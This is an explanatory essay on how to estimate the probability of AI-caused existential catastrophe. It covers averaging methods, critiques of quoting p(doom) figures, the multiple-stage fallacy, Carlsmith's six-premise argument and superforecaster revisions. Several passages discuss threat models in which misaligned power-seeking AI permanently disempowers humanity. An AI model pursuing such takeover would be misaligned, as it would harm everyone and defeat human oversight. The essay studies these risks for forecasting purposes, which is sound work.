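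The technique comes from a 2018 paper on alien life by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. They showed that the average number of civilizations in a model can be large even when there is a good chance that humanity is alone, so the average is a poor guide to whether other civilizations exist. With AI risk, however, the quantity being averaged is already a probability, and someone placing a bet needs the arithmetic mean.

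Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 50 percent or 0.5 percent. Out of 1,000 planets in this position, about 500 would face the higher risk, and 250 of those would have a catastrophe, as would two or three of the other 500. The overall rate is about 25 percent, which is the arithmetic mean of the two risks. The geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.005) = 0.05, or 5 percent, and anyone who offered bets at those odds would lose heavily. Froolow took the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities, but that gives only about 7 percent here.

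The arithmetic mean of Froolow's simulations is about 9.7 percent. Multiplying the mean answers for each step gives the same figure without a simulation, because the answers are drawn independently. The fall from 9.7 to 1.6 percent therefore comes entirely from the choice of average. The original 18.7 percent was higher because Froolow had also averaged the answers to each question as odds, which brings the average closer to 100 percent when most answers are high.

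Froolow described the results as the chances of living in a low-risk or high-risk world, which should be averaged with the arithmetic mean. There is a reasonable case for averaging odds instead when several forecasters are estimating the same number, because it can make better use of confident answers. The headline figure also depended on a few very low answers, and rose to about 7 percent when Froolow removed outliers.

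The spread is still useful for deciding what to study. In Froolow's simulations, the question that best separated low-risk worlds from high-risk ones was whether a misbehaving AI could disempower humanity. Research on containing such systems might therefore reduce the uncertainty most.

### The charge of false precision

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that he also said current risks were low. The post started a dispute about whether anyone should publish such numbers.

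Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that there is no evidence behind an estimate such as "10 percent" for existential risk from AI. Most people who hear that number from a senior scientist will assume that there is. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one, whereas epidemiologists forecasting covid had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biology. Gold, a software engineer, wants AI researchers to explain what could go wrong and leave out the number.

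Splitting the question into premises doesn't solve this problem. If nobody has evidence for the total, there may be no more evidence for the six premises, and multiplying six guesses makes the result look like a calculation. Carlsmith's own estimate varied tenfold with his mood, and his reviewers' answers differed by a factor of several million. With a spread that wide, the estimate may not be within even an order of magnitude of the truth. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess" (Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

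In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) thinks the numbers do political harm. He writes that charts and simulations lend forecasts of doom an "illusory objectivity", and he compares them with the computer models of the 1970s that predicted collapse from overpopulation. He cites the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who calls such methods "technologies of hubris" because they turn disputes about values into technical questions and exclude non-experts. Recht also regards scenarios such as *AI 2027* as design documents for AI companies. That may be a reason to distrust the people who write them, but it doesn't make the scenarios less likely, because companies are more likely to build a system if they want to build it.

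The economist Tim Harford argues that Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts, which is to define the outcome, set a deadline and wait, doesn't work for extinction because nobody would be around to score a correct forecast. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) adds that forecasters can get the number right and still miss what matters. He describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously considered that people might want it in laptops and game consoles.

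People also tend to drop the definitions when they repeat these numbers. Scribner notes that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilization or a loss of control to others. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's 10 percent sounds scientific and makes a wild claim seem authoritative. But she gives his deadline as 2030, when a decade from his post would be 2036.

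Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He called his numbers unstable and asked readers to hold them very lightly, but he published them because he thought they communicated his views better than a phrase like "significant risk" and made disagreement more productive. The reviews support him. If Garfinkel and Kokotajlo had both just called the risk significant, nobody would have known that their estimates differed by a factor of 100 or which premises they disagreed on. Gold's advice to warn people without numbers would hide the same difference.

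This defense works much better for Carlsmith's estimate than for a figure like Hubinger's. A critic can challenge Carlsmith's 40 percent for the third premise and see how the total changes, but with a bare 10 percent, the critic can challenge only the conclusion. Carlsmith also avoided false precision by publishing a range with his 5 percent estimate, which could easily be 1 or 40 percent.

Some people want a number because they have a decision to make. The mathematician Timothy Gowers recently joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. His *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That result depends on the size of the reduction, which is also a guess, and hardly at all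 on whether p(doom) is 5 or 50 percent.

### Forecasts without a list of premises

Forecasters can also skip the premises and estimate the outcome directly. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports direct estimates from a panel of AI experts, surveyed in May and June 2026, and from four leading AI models, asked the same question in September. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. The median of the AI models was 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent.

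These numbers measure something different from Carlsmith's 5 percent by 2070, although they look close to it. The institute's main question was about a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. That could include an AI-made pandemic from which humanity recovered, which Carlsmith's estimate would not count. His estimate would count a permanent AI takeover even if it killed too few people to meet the institute's threshold.

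A looser definition of catastrophe produces much higher estimates. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). The institute's panel gave 0.3 percent by 2030 for its far stricter definition.

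The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also describes the panel's answers to conditional questions. If AI progress is slow up to 2030, the median expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent by 2050. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, the figure is 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. The 10 percent figure equals Carlsmith's estimate with the first two premises met, but the match means little because the two estimates cover different outcomes and deadlines.

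The AI models' forecasts deserve some attention because in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark for scoring forecasts of future events once the outcomes are known. But the forecasts are not entirely independent of human opinion, because each model searches the web and reads sources before it answers, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). It may therefore find the same p(doom) figures that people have been debating.

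Some of the institute's other questions will have answers much sooner. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If it happens, the experts thought there was an even chance it would come by 2035, which implies roughly a 30 percent chance by then. They also gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The AI models forecast smaller harms too, and Harford thinks we might learn something from these about the larger risks.

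Forecasters who did well on such questions would deserve more trust when they estimate harms up to roughly the scale of Carlsmith's fourth premise, a trillion dollars of damage. Their success would not test his fifth premise, the step from that much damage to a permanent loss of human power.

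## Whether multiplying conditional probabilities biases the result

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver published "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom". He listed six stages Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, from the early free-for-all to collecting delegates and surviving the convention. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage, for a product of 1.6 percent, and put Trump's overall chance at about 2 percent.

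By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. On Silver's numbers, he should then have had a 25 percent chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets gave him about 74 percent, and he went on to win it. Yudkowsky made Silver's forecast his main example of the "multiple-stage fallacy", his name for reaching a misleadingly low probability by multiplying guesses for many stages.

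Unlikely things sometimes happen, so Trump's win doesn't show that 2 percent was wrong. The gap between 25 and 74 percent is better evidence that it was, although the comparison is a little unfair to Silver. The traders knew how Trump had passed the four stages, including his margins and the state of his rivals, while Silver could only imagine that he had passed them, without knowing how.

Yudkowsky blames the fallacy on three mistakes: failing to update on the earlier stages, avoiding high probabilities, and leaving out other paths to the same outcome.

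### Failing to update on earlier steps

The probability of a later step should be the one the forecaster would assign after seeing every earlier step happen. People who only imagine those steps tend to adjust their estimates too little.

Suppose an outcome needs six steps, and they all depend on something the forecaster can't see, such as whether a candidate is good at campaigning. In half of possible worlds he is, and every step has a 90 percent chance. In the other half he isn't, and every step has a 10 percent chance. Looked at separately, each step has a 50 percent chance, and six of those multiply to 1.6 percent. The true probability is much higher:

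0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 0.27, or 27 percent

Multiplication gives the same 27 percent if the forecaster updates properly. The first step has a 50 percent chance. If it happens, the candidate is probably good, so the second step has an 82 percent chance. The third step has an 89 percent chance, and each later step has about a 90 percent chance.

A reader can check somebody else's estimate for this mistake by comparing each later probability with what the forecaster would have said about that step alone. If the two are nearly equal, either the steps are unrelated or the forecaster didn't update. The remedy is to make the shared cause a separate step, as Carlsmith recommends in his replies to *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a review by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In Silver's case, that would mean estimating how likely Trump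 was to be an effective campaigner, and then estimating his chances if he was and if he wasn't.

Carlsmith conceded that his estimate might have this problem. He was considering changing the 40 percent he gave the fifth premise, that humanity permanently loses power, to reflect a closer link with the fourth, which involves a trillion dollars of damage. But he doubted that a single hidden cause linked all the premises. For example, it seemed to him that the difficulty of making AI safe had little to do with when advanced AI arrives.

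### Avoiding high probabilities

Six steps at 95 percent each multiply to 74 percent. A forecaster who has read about overconfidence may hesitate to go that high, and giving each step 85 percent instead roughly halves the result, to 38 percent. After Trump passed the fourth stage, the market price implied about 90 percent for one remaining stage and 80 percent for the other. Yudkowsky points out that those numbers would have sounded very overconfident without a market to support them.

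Soares's rule of thumb is that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about every step, n steps pull the answer toward 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it mostly reflected the number of steps. When Soares tested himself, his quick guesses multiplied to 77 percent on a three-step version of the argument and 69 percent on the six-step version.

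That drop is small compared with the disagreements between people. Using the same six premises, Soares got 69 percent, Carlsmith 5 percent and Garfinkel 0.4 percent, so multiplying six probabilities doesn't necessarily produce a low estimate.

The natural test is to rewrite the argument with fewer steps and see whether the answer rises. Carlsmith did this in an appendix. He gave 65 percent to the systems being possible, 35 percent to safe versions being much harder to build, and 20 percent to the unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe, which again multiply to about 5 percent. The 20 percent replaced three premises that had multiplied to 25 percent, so merging them didn't raise their combined probability, although the shorter version also drops the assumption of strong incentives.

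This is a weak check, because Carlsmith already knew his first answer. He said he had grown used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his probabilities consistent. A better test would randomly assign forecasters to the short list or the long one, as Armstrong and colleagues did for estimates of quantities.

### Leaving out other paths

Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the probability that every listed step happens. If the outcome can also come about another way, the product is a lower bound on the outcome's probability.

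The remedy is to give each path its own branch and add them up. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities. Transformative AI arrives (p₁), it takes over the important decisions (p₂), and its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃). If its goals are good at first, it may still be unable to correct them when circumstances change (p₄). Two branches therefore end in doom:

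p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

With every input at 50 percent, the first branch gives 12.5 percent and the second 6.25 percent, for a total of about 19 percent. A forecaster who stopped at the first branch would miss a third of the risk. In another of their illustrations, the inputs are 100, 30, 30 and 50 percent, and the branches give 9 and 10.5 percent, so the second branch, which is easier to forget, contributes more. Even this model leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse by people.

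A forecaster can make sure that nothing is missing by adding a branch for everything else. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, split existential risk by whether AI causes a particular civilization-scale catastrophe:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(no escape from a permanent outcome, given the catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without the catastrophe)

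They don't estimate any of these, but suppose the catastrophe has a 10 percent chance and leads to a permanent outcome one time in five. That branch contributes 2 percentage points to the total. If people also have a 1 percent chance of gradually and permanently losing control in the 90 percent of cases without the catastrophe, the other branch adds 0.9 percentage points. Leaving out that second branch treats its probability as zero.

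Carlsmith accepts that the product of his probabilities is a minimum, but he doesn't think it leaves out much of the risk. He thinks nearly any scenario in which AI takes power involves a trillion dollars of damage along the way. The main exceptions he sees are people building dangerous systems without strong incentives, or failing to make systems safe even though doing so was easy.

Some formal methods now let assessors multiply conditional probabilities along a path to harm and rate several paths separately. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a workbook in which assessors do this and record which assumptions would change the result.

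### Errors in the opposite direction

The chain rule is correct despite these mistakes. People disagree about whether forecasters can accurately estimate the conditional probabilities it requires, and whether they would do better to estimate the final probability directly.

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, had used the method to estimate whether cryonics, or freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. Yudkowsky called his estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were conditional, that he knew of only one likely path to revival, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He agreed that it is hard to update on events one has only imagined. But he noted that businesses routinely multiply the probabilities of each step to predict how many website visitors will become customers,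 and that this works much better than guessing the total. Businesses can measure those steps, though, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe.

Direct guesses are also biased. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel found that most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red than once from a bag that was half red, even though the seven draws had only a 48 percent chance of success. People seem to start from the high probability of a single step and adjust too little for the number of steps, so a direct guess about a long chain can easily be too high.

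Carlsmith similarly argues that compressing many requirements into one or two premises can hide how much has to happen. For example, asking whether the whole story sounds plausible is a poor way to estimate the chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning during a shark attack.

Bar-Hillel also found the opposite bias, in which people underestimate the chance of an outcome that can happen in any of several ways. People preferred an even bet to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red, even though the second bet had a 52 percent chance of winning. A direct guess at the probability of such an outcome can therefore be too low.

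Listing the paths to an outcome can overcorrect. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students about causes of death in the United States. The average estimate for all unnatural causes was 32 percent. When students estimated accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately, the total was 53 percent. The true figure is below 10 percent, so splitting the category increased the error. Kaufman had the same problem in the first version of his cryonics estimate, which had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure.

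The same problem could inflate an estimate of AI risk. Six independent paths to catastrophe at 10 percent each give a total of 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47 percent. If people choose 10 percent for anything that sounds unlikely but possible, and the true figure is 2 percent, the total should be 11 percent. Overlap between the paths also lowers the total. If all six lead to catastrophe in the same 10 percent of possible worlds and in no others, the total is only 10 percent. Anyone who says that the case for doom is "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several paths is enough, should estimate the probability of each path and how far the paths overlap.

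### Whether survival is the outcome that needs every step

When a forecaster splits catastrophe into required steps, the failure of any step counts as survival. Carlsmith also restated his argument this way, estimating the probability that each premise was false, and got a 95 percent chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Soares replied that this didn't address his objection. With six ways to be safe, a forecaster who cautiously gives each one about even odds tends toward a 63 in 64 chance of safety.

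Soares says a real check would list what survival requires. His example lists at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and competent researchers who take it seriously. Somebody trying to sound reasonable might assign these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which multiply to a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Soares stressed that these weren't his own numbers.

Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three requirements. Humanity might get through with less than 20 years, or mediocre researchers might solve the problem if it is easy. The 22.5 percent is therefore also a minimum, in this case for the chance of survival. If humanity had an even chance whenever a requirement was missing, its chance of survival would be 61 percent. A reader who accepted both sets of inputs would know only that the risk was between 5 and 77.5 percent.

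Lifland also argued in his review that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether some particular AI system would defeat humanity, while lasting safety requires that nobody ever deploys such a system. If ten developers each have an independent 95 percent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all ten avoid it is about 60 percent. Lifland's probabilities for the six premises multiplied to 30 percent, and he put the total risk from AI at 35 to 40 percent.

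Thomas Larsen, who later wrote *AI 2027* with Lifland and others, objected that a false premise doesn't guarantee a good future. For example, making AI safe might be easy, but companies that paid the small extra cost could still lose out to companies that didn't. Some of his other examples, such as a dictatorship built with obedient AI, are outside what Carlsmith set out to estimate. Carlsmith raised the same problem with Lifland's suggestion that forecasters start from the good outcomes, since this would bring in misuse and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed, though, that his report could have emphasized the need to stop every dangerous deployment.

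Whether multiplying conditional probabilities biases the result depends on what would happen by default. If dangerous systems are hard to build by accident and easy to contain, several things must go wrong to cause a catastrophe. But if many developers will build them and one mistake is enough for catastrophe, survival depends on several things going right. Carlsmith's third premise, on how hard safety is, covers much of that disagreement, so restructuring the argument can't settle it.

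### What superforecasters did with the six premises

Later evidence comes from a study of superforecasters. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, to have a group of them review Carlsmith's report. The superforecasters first answered alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, and last updated their forecasts in May 2023. The group's figure for each question was the median of its members' latest forecasts.

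| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems are possible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall probability | 5% | 1% |

Good Judgment explained the multiple-stage fallacy to the forecasters and asked whether the products of their conditional probabilities differed from the probabilities they would have given directly. For the group as a whole, the directly stated probability was five times the product of the medians. Yudkowsky would predict a difference in this direction. The difference would also fit Bar-Hillel's result if the direct answers were too high.

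The gap could also appear without any bias, because the product of the median estimates can differ from the median of the forecasters' products. Suppose three forecasters estimate two steps. One says 90 and 10 percent, another says 10 and 90, and the third says 10 and 10. Their products are 9, 9 and 1 percent, so the median product is 9 percent. But the median for each step is 10 percent, and multiplying those medians gives 1 percent. This ninefold gap comes entirely from how the answers were combined. Comparing each forecaster's product with their own direct estimate would avoid this problem.

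The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith did to the first three premises, but their final estimate was far lower, mainly because they gave only a 5 percent chance, an eighth of his figure, that a trillion-dollar disaster would lead to humanity permanently losing power. A reluctance to use extreme numbers can't explain this gap, since 5 percent is far from the middle of the range. Carlsmith changed his estimate only a little in response. He wanted arguments as well as numbers, and he regarded the sixth premise as mostly a question of ethics, on which a forecasting record counts for less.

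### Ten steps to transformative AI

The same dispute arises over when transformative AI will arrive. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the chance of such AI by 2043 at about 10 to 45 percent. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They counted AI as transformative only if it could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour.

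| Step by 2043, given the earlier steps | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
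| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| Product | 0.4% |

In "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely", Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy, and admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Even 80 percent for every step would give only 11 percent. They argued that their steps were general enough to cover the realistic paths, and that they had estimated each probability assuming the earlier steps had happened. Some of those adjustments lowered the total. For example, they thought that inventing transformative AGI would itself make war and regulation more likely, because rival countries and frightened workers would react.

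One critic replied that each added condition makes a probability harder to judge, so a long chain almost certainly contains an underestimate. He supported this with the same method he was criticizing, by multiplying six guesses of his own.

More specific objections are stronger. The probabilities of the last five steps multiply to 38 percent, so the total could never exceed that even if all the technology were certain. Those probabilities partly reflect how much can go wrong over two decades, but wars and depressions would have far less time to interfere if the technology arrived in 2030. The steps on running costs and chip production also both depend on how much computation the AI needs, so both become easy if it needs little.

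Running costs lower the estimate more than any other step, and that step depends on a Fermi estimate of the brain's computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, allowing for an error of four orders of magnitude either way, while Carlsmith had thought 10¹⁵ was probably enough. Matching the lower end of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range would take about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full speed, while Carlsmith's figure would take only one, which rents for a few dollars an hour.

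By late 2026 the steps that concern software look much more likely than they did in 2023. The best public models have a time horizon of 27 hours, and they probably use far less computation on such tasks than the 10²⁰ FLOP per second that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attributed to a brain. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second to produce 100 tokens a second, so a model could use a thousand times as much and still be three orders of magnitude below the brain estimate. Success at software is much weaker evidence about robots, and it doesn't show that a model can learn a new job as it works.

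If a reader now gives 90 percent to the algorithms, 80 percent to fast learning, and 70 percent each to running costs and chip production, and leaves the other six numbers alone, the product rises twentyfold, to 8 percent. That is still far below the forecasts that Growiec and Prettner collected in April 2026, which included a median date of 2032 on the prediction site Metaculus, though the definitions differ. The 60 percent for robots and the 38 percent for avoiding all five kinds of derailment account for most of the remaining reduction, so a critic should challenge those numbers.
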